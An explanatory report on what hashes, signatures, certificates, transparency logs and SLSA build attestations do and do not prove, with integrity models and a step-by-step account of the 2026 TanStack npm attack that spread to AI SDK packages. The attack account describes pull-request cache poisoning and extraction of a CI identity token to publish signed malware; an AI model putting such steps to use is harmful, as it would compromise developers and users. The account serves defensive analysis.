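# Integrity and trustworthiness in provenance schemes for AI models, data, media and agent memory

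## What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

Provenance is the recorded origin and history of an object. A provenance scheme attaches such a record to a digital object, such as a program, a photograph or the file of numbers that makes up an AI model. It uses cryptography so that a recipient can check who issued the record and whether anyone has changed the object since. These checks don't show whether the object is accurate or safe. In May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious packages with valid provenance records under the name of TanStack, a group of free JavaScript libraries. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), an analysis by the project behind a standard for such records, reports that nothing in them differed from the records on legitimate releases.

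Provenance schemes for software, models, training data, media and AI agent memory all combine the same few cryptographic tools. Each tool checks a narrow claim and relies on assumptions that it cannot verify.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and computes from it a short string of fixed length, the hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists three properties that a good function should have:

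- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest.
- Preimage resistance: given only a digest, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
- Second preimage resistance: given one input, nobody can feasibly find another with the same digest.

Different files with the same digest must exist, because there are more possible files than digests. The difficulty of finding them protects the user. For SHA-256, it takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts to find any two files with the same digest (a collision) and around 2²⁵⁶ to find a file with a given digest (a preimage). A collision takes fewer attempts because the searcher can match any two of the files tried so far.

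This kind of assumption can fail. NIST deprecated the older hash function SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, citing a published attack and the growing threat of brute force. Collisions are dangerous for signatures because an attacker can prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same digest, persuade someone to sign the harmless one, then attach the signature to the harmful one.

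A successful hash check proves that a file has the same contents as the one used to compute the expected digest, provided that the hash function has not been broken and the digest came from a reliable source. An attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the digest printed beside it too.

Fisa (2026), in *Caleta*, draws this line for language models that people run on their own computers. Caleta is a program that checks a model file before loading it. It reads the expected size *b* and the expected digest *h* from a manifest, a list of files with their declared properties, and goes ahead only if the file *a* satisfies

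|a| = b and SHA256(a) = h.

Fisa tested the digest check on a real model file of 491,400,032 bytes, and it worked as intended. Fisa notes that a match does not identify who supplied the expected digest or establish that the manifest is truthful or the model is safe to open. Another process could also swap the file between the check and loading. Caleta labels its verification reports "integrity only" because of these limits.

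### Keyed hashes and signatures

Anyone can compute a plain digest, so anyone who alters a file can compute a fresh digest to go with it. A keyed hash closes that gap by mixing in a secret. The standard construction is HMAC, the keyed-hash message authentication code. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, define the output, or tag, as

T = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M)).

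Here *M* is the message, *H* is a hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. *K₀* is the secret key, adjusted to the hash function's block length (64 bytes for SHA-256). The symbol ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The two pads are fixed values that turn the key into two different versions. The sender hashes the message with one version, then hashes the result with the other. The second hash is needed because, with a function such as SHA-256, an outsider who had seen one tag made by a single hash of key and message could calculate a valid tag for a longer message without learning the key.

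The recipient, who holds the same key as the sender, recalculates the tag and compares it with the one received. A match proves that someone who knows the key made the tag for exactly this message. This assumes that nobody outside the intended group has the key. Sönmez Turan and Brandão point out that the assurance does not extend to a third party outside the group, because the recipient could have produced the same tag.

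A digital signature removes this limit by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key for making signatures and publishes a matching public key that can only check them. RSA, one of three techniques in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), works this way, and small numbers are enough to show how.

Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is the pair (33, 7), and the digest of a file is 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A verifier raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The verifier also hashes the file and gets 4, so the signature matches. If someone had changed the file so that its digest was 5, the two numbers would differ.

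Anyone who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, 7, in a few lines. Real RSA keys therefore replace 33 with a product of two primes that is at least 2,048 bits long, or over 600 decimal digits. Real systems also pad the digest in a prescribed way before signing. The standard warns that its algorithms will probably not withstand a large quantum computer.

A successful signature check proves that the file is exactly what somebody signed with the private key matching this public key. NIST calls this step verification and distinguishes it from validation, which adds evidence that the public key belongs to the named signer, that the key is mathematically sound, and that the signer held the private key at the time of signing. Without evidence of ownership, to use NIST's example, anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim that the President of the United States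 had signed it. The private key must also have stayed secret, because a signature made with a stolen key passes the same check.

According to NIST, a failed verification shows only that the signature does not verify for that data with that key, not whether the data is correct.

### Certificates, revocation and timestamps

A certificate is a small file in which a certification authority, an organization that checks identities, states that a public key belongs to a named owner and signs that statement. To check the signature, a verifier needs the authority's public key, which may come with a certificate from a higher authority, and so on. The chain ends at a trust anchor, which *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (RFC 4949; Shirey, 2007) defines as an established point of trust from which a user begins to validate certificates. Web browsers come with a file of trust anchors, which few users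 ever look at.

A valid certificate proves that the authority signed a statement linking this name to this public key. Anyone relying on the certificate assumes that the authority checked the applicant's identity properly, guarded its own private key, and tested whether the applicant held the matching private key. NIST warns that without that test, a dishonest applicant might register somebody else's public key and then claim to have written that person's messages. Shirey advises against the phrase "trust chain" for a similar reason: a user can confirm every signature along the path and still have good reason to distrust one of the authorities on it.

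Private keys are sometimes stolen, so an authority needs a way to revoke a certificate, which means withdrawing it before it expires. The authority publishes a signed list of revoked certificates, and a careful verifier checks the latest list or asks the authority for the certificate's current status. A certificate's absence from the list proves only that the authority had not revoked it when it issued the list. The thief's signatures will pass verification until the owner notices and reports the theft, the authority revokes the certificate, and the verifier learns of the revocation.

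Revocation also casts doubt on everything the owner signed honestly before the theft. A trusted timestamp can preserve trust in those older signatures. The requester sends a digest to a timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs the two together. *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications* (Barker, 2006) defines this authority as an entity that others trust to give accurate time, which is also the main assumption behind the timestamp. A valid timestamp proves that the data existed no later than the stated time, provided that the authority's clock was right and its key was safe. It does not show when the data was created, because an old file can receive a new stamp, or whether the contents are still current.

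### Merkle trees and transparency logs

A publisher with a million files could sign each one. A Merkle tree, which takes its name from the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, allows one signature to cover them all. Take four files, A, B, C and D. The publisher hashes each file, then hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes the two results together:

```
hA = H(A)    hB = H(B)    hC = H(C)    hD = H(D)
hAB = H(hA ‖ hB)          hCD = H(hC ‖ hD)
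root = H(hAB ‖ hCD)
```

The publisher signs only the root. Someone who has received file C can check it without seeing A, B or D, using just two more values, hD and hAB. They hash C to get hC, join it to hD and hash again to get hCD, then join hAB to hCD and hash once more. If the result equals the signed root, C is one of the files the publisher placed under it. Changing a single letter in C would change hC, hCD and the root.

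The saving grows with the number of files, because each doubling adds only one digest to the proof. For 1,048,576 files, a proof consists of 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The check is reliable only if the hash function is collision-resistant and the root really came from the publisher. Careful designs also put one marker in front of a file and a different one in front of a pair of digests before hashing, so that an attacker cannot present the 64 bytes of hA ‖ hB as a file. The proof shows only that a file is in the collection, and the publisher may have left out other files that should be there.

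A transparency log is a public list of entries, such as certificates or signatures. The operator may add entries, but nobody may remove them. The operator keeps the entries in a Merkle tree and signs a new root at intervals. Anyone can then ask for proof that an entry is in the log, as with file C.

Anyone can also ask for proof that the operator has not altered earlier entries. Suppose entries E and F are added to the original four, and let hEF be the hash of their two digests joined together. The new root is then H(old root ‖ hEF). The operator provides hEF, and anyone who kept the old root can compute this hash and compare it with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

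Both proofs can succeed even if the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows one of them only to a chosen victim. People discover this only if they compare the signed roots they have received. A log also accepts malicious entries as readily as honest ones, but it makes them public, so a key's owner who checks the log can spot a signature they never made.

### Attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about an object by a named party or system. It usually identifies the object by its hash and makes a claim about it, such as that a certain service built a package from particular source code or that a reviewer approved a change. Most provenance records for software take this form.

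A valid attestation proves that the holder of the signing key made this statement about the object with this digest. Relying on that statement requires all the assumptions behind signatures and certificates, and also the assumption that the party making it was in a position to know the facts and reported them truthfully. SLSA describes a build attestation as a record of what the build platform observed. The record is evidence of what happened, and the recipient must decide whether that was good enough. A true statement can therefore accompany a harmful object, as with the TanStack packages, whose attestations named the correct source repository and build procedure.

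### Three kinds of integrity, and two kinds of trust

Much confusion about these tools comes from the word "integrity". NIST's online glossary lists more than twenty definitions of it from the institute's publications. In most of them, integrity means that nobody has altered the data without permission. In a few, which concern satellite navigation and similar services, it means the degree of trust that a user can place in the correctness of the information. A file can easily have integrity in one sense but not the other.

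Shirey separates three properties:

- Data integrity is the property that no accident and no unauthorized act has altered the data, destroyed it or caused its loss.
- Source integrity is the property that data deserves reliance because its sources, and the procedures that handled it, deserve reliance.
- Correctness integrity is the property that the information which the data represents is accurate and consistent.

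Shirey cautions that "correctness integrity" is neither well known nor precisely defined, and asks writers who use the term to define it. Distinguishing it from data integrity and source integrity is still useful, because the cryptographic tools fall almost entirely under data integrity. Hashes, keyed hashes and signatures can detect changes but, as Shirey notes of all data integrity services, cannot prevent them. A signature with a certificate also provides what Shirey calls data origin authentication, which confirms that data came from the source it claims. This is necessary but far from sufficient for judging source integrity, since a person can know exactly who sent a file and have no reason to rely on the sender. None of these tools gives direct evidence of correctness integrity.

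Shirey gives "Biba integrity" as another name for source integrity. The name comes from a formal model in which labels mark how credible each piece of data is, and rules based on those labels determine who may read or change it.

The glossary also distinguishes trusted from trustworthy. Shirey defines trust as a feeling of certainty, sometimes based on inconclusive evidence, that a system will not fail or that it meets its specifications. A trustworthy system is one that people trust and that warrants their trust, because someone can convincingly validate its behavior, for instance through formal analysis or code review. The separate entry for "trusted system" blurs this distinction a little, since it describes a system that operates as expected even under attack. But a component is "trusted" if the security of the whole system depends on its flawless operation. In that sense, a browser's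 user trusts every authority in the built-in list from the day of installation, however those authorities behave.

Shirey also advises treating any component of unknown or suspicious provenance as deliberately malicious. A component of known provenance may still be untrustworthy, because knowing its provenance removes only one reason for suspicion.

### A signed file about a bridge

Suppose an engineer in a county roads office writes a file with one sentence, "The bridge holds 40 tonnes", and signs it. A trucking company downloads the file and checks the signature against the engineer's certificate before it sends a heavy load across.

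| Case | What happened | Signature check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered file | The limit is 40 tonnes. After the signing, an attacker changes "40" to "60". | Fails | Data integrity, correctness integrity |
| Stolen key | The limit is 40 tonnes. A thief signs a new file that gives 60. | Passes | Source integrity, correctness integrity |
| Honest mistake | The limit is 30 tonnes. The engineer misread a table. | Passes | Correctness integrity |
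| Lying signer | The limit is 30 tonnes. The engineer knows it and signs 40 for a bribe. | Passes | Source integrity, correctness integrity |

The signature shows only whether the file has changed since the engineer signed it. If the attacker signed the altered version with a different key, the check against the engineer's certificate would still fail, unless a certification authority had issued a false certificate in the engineer's name. The check would also fail after a well-meant change. If the true limit were 30 tonnes and a colleague corrected the figure without asking for a new signature, the company would reject the file even though it was now accurate.

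The stolen key leaves data integrity intact, because the company receives exactly the bytes the thief signed. The other tools can help, but only after a delay. A transparency log would let the engineer spot a signature they had not made. The authority could then revoke the certificate, and timestamps would help separate the engineer's earlier files from the thief's.

None of this helps with the honest mistake. The certificate is current, the timestamp is accurate and the log entry is in its place, but the bridge still holds only 30 tonnes. Better evidence would come from testing the bridge itself under load or having a second engineer calculate its capacity independently. The second engineer could sign an attestation to the result, but the company would then depend on that calculation being right.

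When an engineer signs a false figure, the company relying on it cannot tell whether the engineer lied or made an honest mistake. The signature becomes useful only after the damage, when the company wants to show a court who vouched for the figure. NIST calls this non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot easily deny the signature later. The engineer's best remaining defense would be to claim that somebody had stolen the signing key.

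## How much a valid signature should change a judgement of safety

A valid signature can be evidence that an object is safe, though not proof, because it rules out some attacks. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) defends signing on this ground. The signature travels with the file, so a recipient can check a copy no matter how many mirrors and proxies it passed through. If an attacker who controls only a mirror alters the file, the check will fail. How much a valid signature should lower the recipient's estimate of risk depends on how many malicious objects would also pass the check.

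### The calculation

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Let M mean that a software release is malicious, B that it is benign, and S that it carries a valid signature. P(S | M) is the probability that a malicious release carries a valid signature.

The probability that a release is both malicious and signed is P(S | M) × P(M). The probability that it is both benign and signed is P(S | B) × P(B). Every signed release falls into one of these two groups, so the malicious share of all signed releases is

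P(M | S) = P(S | M) P(M) / [P(S | M) P(M) + P(S | B) P(B)].

Dividing this by the matching expression for benign releases gives a shorter form:

P(M | S) / P(B | S) = [P(M) / P(B)] × [P(S | M) / P(S | B)].

The left side is the odds that a signed release is malicious. The first bracket is the odds before anyone looked at the signature. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the signature changes those odds. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, while a ratio of 1 means the signature carries no information about safety, even if the cryptography is sound.

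Here is an illustrative example with invented figures. Suppose that 1 release in 1,000 is malicious, that 99% of benign releases carry valid signatures and that 10% of malicious ones do. Then

P(M | S) = (0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0001011,

or about 1 in 9,900. The signature has cut the risk roughly tenfold. Now suppose that attackers find ways into the signing pipeline, the set of systems that build and sign releases, and 90% of malicious releases come out with valid signatures. The risk given a signature is then about 1 in 1,100, hardly better than the 1 in 1,000 that applied before the check.

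| Malicious releases with a valid signature | Risk if the signature is valid | Risk if there is no valid signature |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 12 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 101 |
| 100% | 1 in 990 | 0 |

The verifier performs the same check in every row and gets the same result. Only the attackers' behavior differs.

### Attackers respond to the check

The 10% figure depends on whether anyone enforces signatures. While users freely install unsigned software, an attacker has little reason to buy a certificate or steal a key. Once users start to refuse unsigned software, only signed attacks succeed, so the remaining attackers learn to sign. A figure from before enforcement is therefore a poor guide to the risk afterwards.

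Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, examined 3.2 million malicious or unwanted Windows files with signatures attached. After 2012, attackers increasingly used certificates from legitimate authorities, possibly because Windows had begun to verify signatures. Files signed with such certificates were four times as numerous in 2017–2023 as in 2010–2016. Because this compares counts rather than shares of all malware, part of the growth may reflect more malware or better collection.

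The same data show why S has to mean "passes verification" and not just "has a signature". Zhao and colleagues classed about 1.33 million files as outright malware. Nearly 1.1 million of them had signatures that were malformed or did not match the file, often because the attacker had copied them from other software. Another 228,206 had certificates from public authorities, which had revoked fewer than 18% of those certificates, and 91,346 of these files still passed Microsoft's verification tool, including its revocation checks.

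Attackers can also take over a real publisher's release process. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) cites CCleaner, a Windows cleanup program whose malicious version was signed with a certificate that was valid at the time. The certificate authority revoked the certificate after the breach became known.

The likelihood ratio can even exceed 1. *Understanding Code Signing Abuse in Malware Campaigns*, a 2018 analysis of 3 million software downloads by the security company Trend Micro, found that 66% of malicious files were signed, compared with 30.7% of benign ones. The ratio is about 2.15, so in that sample a signature more than doubled the odds that a file was malicious. However, "malicious" included adware and other unwanted programs, whose makers often hold certificates in their own names, and Trend Micro could not classify most of the files. About 86% of droppers, programs that install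 other malware, were signed, compared with about 1% of banking malware. Trend Micro attributes this difference to the price of certificates, which leads criminals to buy them for the program that has to run first on a victim's machine.

Websites went through a similar change. A browser's padlock icon means that the connection is encrypted and that the site holds a valid certificate for its address. TechBeacon's *How do you protect your users against phishing?* reports that 49% of phishing sites displayed the padlock in the third quarter of 2018, up from 25% a year earlier. Some of that rise came from a general push to encrypt the web. Google's Chromium Blog later reported that nearly all phishing sites use encrypted connections, and that only 11% of participants in a 2021 study understood precisely what the padlock meant. When nearly all sites, honest and dishonest, have certificates, the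 likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Enforcing signatures is still useful because it can stop attackers who cannot sign. In a million releases with the proportions of the first row, 1,000 are malicious and 100 of those are signed. If users enforce signatures and the other 900 attackers give up, all the remaining malicious releases are signed, but the risk given a signature is still about 1 in 9,900. That risk rises only if the blocked attackers find a way to sign. The ratio of malicious to benign signed releases is therefore the useful quantity to track, since a high P(S | M) alone can mislead.

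### When the signature is missing

In the first row of the table, a missing signature raises the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 12. That jump depends on the assumption that 99% of benign releases are signed, but attestations are far rarer than that. PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, reported that 17% of uploads in 2025 included one (*PyPI in 2025: A Year in Review*). *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found attestations on the latest release of 2.0% to 6.6% of packages across four large registries.

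Suppose that 17% of benign releases have attestations and that no attacker ever obtains one, which is the most favorable assumption possible. With 1 release in 1,000 malicious, the risk for a release without an attestation is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.83 × 0.999) ≈ 1 in 830.

At 2% adoption, it would be about 1 in 980. A user who avoided every package without an attestation would reject nearly the whole registry and learn almost nothing about any single package in it.

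A missing attestation should be more informative when the same package used to have one. Since November 2025, pnpm, a package manager that installs JavaScript packages from the npm registry, has had an optional rule that refuses any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested the rule and found that only 17.5% of attacked npm packages had any earlier evidence to compare with. In a set of reconstructed attacks, the rule flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them through by using the access they already had to add evidence. The paper's threat model excludes attackers who control the project's build workflow, whose releases carry the usual evidence anyway.

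The rule also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages. Semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an older version, caused 14 of these failures. Comparing releases only within the same version line would admit such fixes, but it would also have admitted axios 0.30.4, a malicious release that an attacker published in March 2026 from a maintainer's stolen account.

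### Biba: bad input lowers the level of its reader

Bayes' rule requires a starting estimate of how many objects are bad, which a signature cannot provide. Someone has to make that estimate by examining the objects or the procedures that make them. Computer scientists studied where that judgement is needed long before anyone signed software packages in bulk.

Kenneth Biba presented his integrity model in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. He defines integrity as adherence to a code of behavior and adds that this implies no judgement about the quality of that code. Biba assumes that an outside agency has already found the system to work properly, and the model is meant to keep it working that way.

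Biba divides a computer system into subjects, which are active programs, and objects, which are passive stores of data such as files. Each has an integrity level, written il. An object's level reflects the damage that sabotaging it could cause, and a program's level depends on how far its user is trusted not to make malicious changes. The "low-water mark" policy then applies two rules to a subject s and an object o:

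- After s reads o, the level of s becomes min(il(s), il(o)).
- s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).

For example, a build program might start at a high integrity level. It reads the company's own source code, which is also high, and stays at that level. It then reads a package by an unknown author, which has a low level, and drops to low. The system now blocks it from writing the finished release into a high-level folder.

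Biba proves that the last object in any chain of reads and writes never has a higher integrity level than the first. This is because a program's level is no higher than that of anything it has read, and it can write only at or below its own level. A third rule stops a low-level program from getting around these limits by calling a higher-level one.

Biba acknowledges that, because levels only go down under this policy, a program can lock itself out of files it needs by reading lower-level data, and the only remedy is to restart it. Biba also describes a strict policy, which most people now mean by "the Biba model", that forbids a program to read anything below its own level. A looser "ring" policy lets a program read anything but leaves it responsible for validating what it reads. Another variant blocks nothing and only records how far low-level data has spread, much like the labels some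 designers attach to AI agents' memories.

The model implies that a signer's good reputation does not make up for inputs with a low integrity level. If a trusted company builds a release from an unreliable package and signs it, the release deserves no more reliance than the package, unless somebody has checked the package. An ordinary signature does not record the lowest integrity level among the inputs. According to MITRE's report, the strict policy also prevents sabotage only to the extent that people have assigned the levels properly.

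### Clark and Wilson: certified procedures and a count of the stock

Biba's low-water mark policy has no way to raise the integrity level of data after someone has checked and cleaned it. Businesses routinely check and clean data, and in 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney built a model around this practice. *Commercial Security*, a summary from the University of Cambridge's computer laboratory, explains that they start from the idea that business data is a model of something real. For example, a stock list describes goods on shelves, so anyone can check the list by counting the goods.

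A warehouse following their model would work like this:

1. A verification procedure confirms that the stock list is in a valid state. Auditors also compare it with a physical count.
2. From then on, only approved "transformation procedures" may change the list. Before approving one, a person certifies that it always turns a valid list into another valid list.
3. The system identifies each user and lets them run only particular procedures on particular data. Different people order goods, record their arrival and authorize payment, so a false entry should clash with somebody else's record unless they conspire.
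4. Figures from outside, such as a number typed at a keyboard, do not count as reliable until a certified procedure has accepted them. It may also reject them.
5. Every procedure writes enough to a log, which nobody can erase, for an auditor to reconstruct what happened.

The reasoning resembles mathematical induction. If the list was valid at the start, and every permitted step keeps a valid list valid, then the list is valid now. People established both premises by looking at the warehouse and examining the procedures. Clark and Wilson call this work certification and separate it from enforcement, which a computer can do alone by checking identities and blocking unapproved changes.

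Signatures belong on the enforcement side. A signature check covers the simplest case of the induction, in which the file has not changed since the signer approved it, so any faults it had then are still there. If a thief empties a shelf overnight, the signed stock list will still pass verification, and only a count will reveal the loss. Before relying on the list, a buyer would want to know who certified the procedure behind it and when somebody last compared it with the shelves. Software is harder to check this way because there are no goods to count. The nearest equivalent is a specification of what the program should do, which has to be precise enough to test against.

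### Thompson: a compiler that adds what no source contains

Certifying a procedure by reading its source code also has a weakness, which Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, demonstrated in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The attack targets a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into a binary that a machine can run. Thompson builds the attack from two harmless facts.

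First, a program can print an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material and will reproduce that too.

The second is that a compiler can retain information that is no longer in its source. The compiler for the C language is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. Suppose its programmers want it to recognize `\v` as the symbol for a vertical tab, which has the character code 11. The existing compiler does not recognize the symbol, so they write 11 into the source, compile it and install the result. They can then replace the 11 with `\v`, because the installed compiler recognizes it. Each binary then passes the number on to the next, though it no longer appears in the source.

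Thompson then puts the two together:

1. Modify the compiler's source so that it recognizes the source of the Unix login program. When it does, it inserts code that accepts a secret password alongside the real one.
2. Add a second modification that recognizes the compiler's own source and inserts both modifications into the new compiler. The self-copying trick makes this possible.
3. Compile this source once and install the resulting binary as the official compiler.
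4. Delete both modifications from the source.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but the installed compiler binary puts both modifications back whenever somebody compiles the compiler, and makes the login program accept the secret password whenever somebody compiles that. The attacker needs access only once, to install the binary. A large enough rewrite of either program might stop the binary's patterns from matching. Thompson concludes that no amount of checking source code will protect a user from untrusted code. The same trick would work in an assembler, a loader or processor microcode, where it would be even harder to find.

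Suppose an honest company compiles its login program with this compiler and signs everything. The signatures on the source and the binary are both valid, and reviewers find nothing wrong with the source. An attestation that this compiler produced this binary from this source would also be true. Rebuilding the program with the same compiler would produce the same malicious binary, so an independent rebuild helps only if it uses a different compiler. As in the last row of the table, the valid signature barely changes the risk.

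## Build attestations and malicious packages with valid provenance

Thompson hid his attack in the build, the step that turns source code into the file people install. A build attestation is a signed record of that step. AI developers install packages from public registries such as PyPI and npm to train models, call them over the internet and connect them to other programs. Between December 2024 and September 2026, attackers repeatedly published malicious versions of packages on these registries. Some versions had no provenance, and others had provenance that passed every check.

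### What the attestation contains

Many projects build their packages with a workflow, a script of steps that a build service runs when something happens in the source repository, such as the merging of a change. GitHub Actions is the code-hosting site GitHub's service for this. The usual format for describing the result comes from SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. A SLSA provenance statement has these main fields:

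| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `subject` | The package's name and digest |
| `buildType` | The kind of build, which determines how to read the parameters |
| `externalParameters` | Inputs that the project chose, such as the repository, workflow file and branch |
| `internalParameters` | Inputs that the build platform set |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Files that the build used, with their digests, such as the exact version of the source code |
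| `builder.id` | The platform that ran the build |
| `metadata` | The identifier of the run and its start and end times |

SLSA does not require the list of dependencies to be complete. For an npm package built on GitHub, the list normally has a single entry, the version of the source code. If the job also loads files from a cache, the statement does not list them.

### Signing without a stored key

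Projects used to keep a signing key or registry password in their build service, where a thief could copy it and use it months later. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, uses the identity of the build job instead:

1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token, a short signed file that names the repository, workflow, branch and version of the code. The token follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons on websites.
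2. The job creates a new key pair and sends the public key, along with the token, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority.
3. Fulcio checks GitHub's signature on the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the workflow. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
4. The job signs the provenance statement with the private key, then discards the key.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and the time. A verifier can confirm years later that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

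Both npm and PyPI accept similar tokens for uploads, a feature called trusted publishing. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish a package, and the registry then accepts uploads from jobs with a matching token. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends this over long-lived passwords because a thief has to use a stolen token almost immediately. However, the token identifies the whole job, so any program that runs inside the job and obtains the token can sign and publish in the project's name.

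### The SLSA levels

The value of a provenance statement depends on how well the build platform resists interference. SLSA's *Build*, the part of the specification that covers this, defines three levels of assurance:

- Level 1 requires a record of who built the package, by what process and from what source. The record may be unsigned and is trivial to forge, but it helps to catch honest mistakes, such as a release from the wrong version of the code.
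- Level 2 requires a hosted platform that generates and signs the provenance. This protects the package from changes after the build. Forging the record takes a deliberate attack, although the attack may be easy.
- Level 3 requires the platform to stop builds from influencing one another, even within one project, and to keep signing secrets away from the steps that the project defines. This protects against tampering during the build.

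According to SLSA's analysis of the TanStack attack, the recipient at Level 2 relies on every developer who can influence the project's build. At Level 3, the recipient relies on the platform. Level 2 is still useful against an attacker who registers an impostor package, because the attacker cannot produce provenance from the real project's repository.

### The TanStack attack

TanStack's packages had Level 2 provenance. The attacker used three weaknesses in sequence, according to SLSA's analysis and TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), which founder Tanner Linsley published on the day of the attack.

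The first was a workflow that ran outsiders' code with too many privileges. Outsiders contribute to an open-source project by editing a copy of its repository (a fork) and sending a pull request, a proposal to merge the edits. GitHub normally restricts what workflows can do with code from a fork, and requires a maintainer's approval if the contributor is new. The `pull_request_target` trigger skips the approval and runs the workflow in the main repository's security context. This is safe for tasks such as labeling pull requests, but TanStack also used it for a workflow that measured the size of its packages, which required building the contributor's code.

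On 10 May 2026 the attacker forked TanStack's router repository and renamed the fork to keep it out of searches for forks. The next morning the attacker opened a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build". The measuring workflow ran the pull request's malicious code, while the project's ordinary test workflow was on hold pending an approval that was never given.

The second weakness was a shared cache. Build services store downloaded packages so that later runs can reuse them, and at TanStack the measuring workflow and the release workflow shared one cache. The attacker's code put altered files where the release workflow would look for them. The measuring workflow ran untrusted code in a job with read-only permissions, which were meant to contain it, but on GitHub those permissions do not restrict writing to the cache. GitHub saved the poisoned entry at 11:29 UTC. Two minutes later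 the attacker reset the pull request so that it showed no changed files, closed it and deleted the branch.

The poisoned cache went unnoticed for almost eight hours. At about 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the cache and ran the attacker's programs.

These programs then used the third weakness: code in the release job could reach the job's identity token. The workflow needed permission to request a token for trusted publishing. The attacker's code extracted the token from the memory of the process running the job and uploaded packages straight to npm. The workflow skipped its own publishing step because the tests had failed, but new versions still appeared on npm at 19:20. A second merge had started another run, which released a second set at 19:26. The attacker published 84 versions in total, two for each of 42 packages.

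Nobody had stolen an npm password or edited the release workflow. According to Linsley, the attack needed all three weaknesses, and none was new. The attacker had copied the code for extracting the token from an earlier attack, including the comment crediting its source.

OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the project's security advisory in a public database, lists what the malware did on a machine that installed one of these versions. It collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub, npm and remote logins. It also looked up other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malicious code, so it spread as a worm.

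An outside researcher posted a full analysis at about 19:50. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases. npm does not let a project remove a package that others depend on, so TanStack's maintainers had to wait for npm's staff to withdraw most of the malicious versions. Linsley considers it lucky that the malicious code broke the tests. A more careful attacker could have kept publishing unnoticed for hours.

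### Why the attestations were accurate

The attestations correctly named the repository, the builder (a GitHub-hosted machine) and the process (the release workflow on the main branch). The token was also genuine, so Fulcio issued a certificate.

The format has no place to record which step in the job made the package, and the poisoned cache was not among the listed dependencies. In Biba's terms, the release job had read low-integrity data but kept its high integrity level. Linsley notes that trusted publishing involves no review of individual releases, and suggests either bringing back a manual check or finding a way to detect uploads from unexpected steps.

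### The spread to AI packages

The worm reached more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the infection to a developer's device and reports no effect on the company's infrastructure. Late on 11 May, the attackers uploaded nine versions of three Mistral packages to npm. These versions did nothing because they called a file that did not exist.

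A malicious version of Mistral's Python library, 2.4.6, did work. It was on PyPI for about three hours, starting shortly after midnight UTC. On Linux, it began collecting credentials as soon as a program loaded the library. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* reports that Mistral's repository had no code or workflow run matching this version, and that the upload bypassed the company's usual trusted publishing. The attack on TanStack began with valid provenance and led to this malicious package within hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* also lists packages from UiPath, which makes automation software, and Guardrails AI, which makes tools for checking the output of language models.

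### Were these Level 3 attestations?

According to several reports, the TanStack packages had valid Level 3 provenance. The security company Snyk made a similar claim about the provenance the worm could produce in an attack on the AntV charting libraries a week later. The SLSA project agrees that the signatures were valid but rejects the Level 3 label.

A provenance statement has no field for its level, so a Level 2 statement and a Level 3 statement can look the same and pass the same signature check, which may explain the confusion. Verifiers have to decide which builders they accept and what level each one has reached. According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 because the project's own build steps can access the signing process. Projects on GitHub can reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow that someone else controls.

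SLSA lists three Level 3 rules that the attack broke. A build must not be able to plant false entries in another build's cache, access the platform's secrets, or influence a later build's environment. A platform that enforced these rules would have kept the poisoned files out of the release job, and SLSA concludes that Level 3 would have prevented the attack.

That conclusion is almost true by definition, since a platform that permits cache poisoning does not meet Level 3. It does little to help users decide whether a particular platform enforces the rules. As a practical test, *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of conference slides, suggests asking whether an attacker who completely takes over a build job can still produce a trusted attestation. In the TanStack case of May 2026, an attacker could do so.

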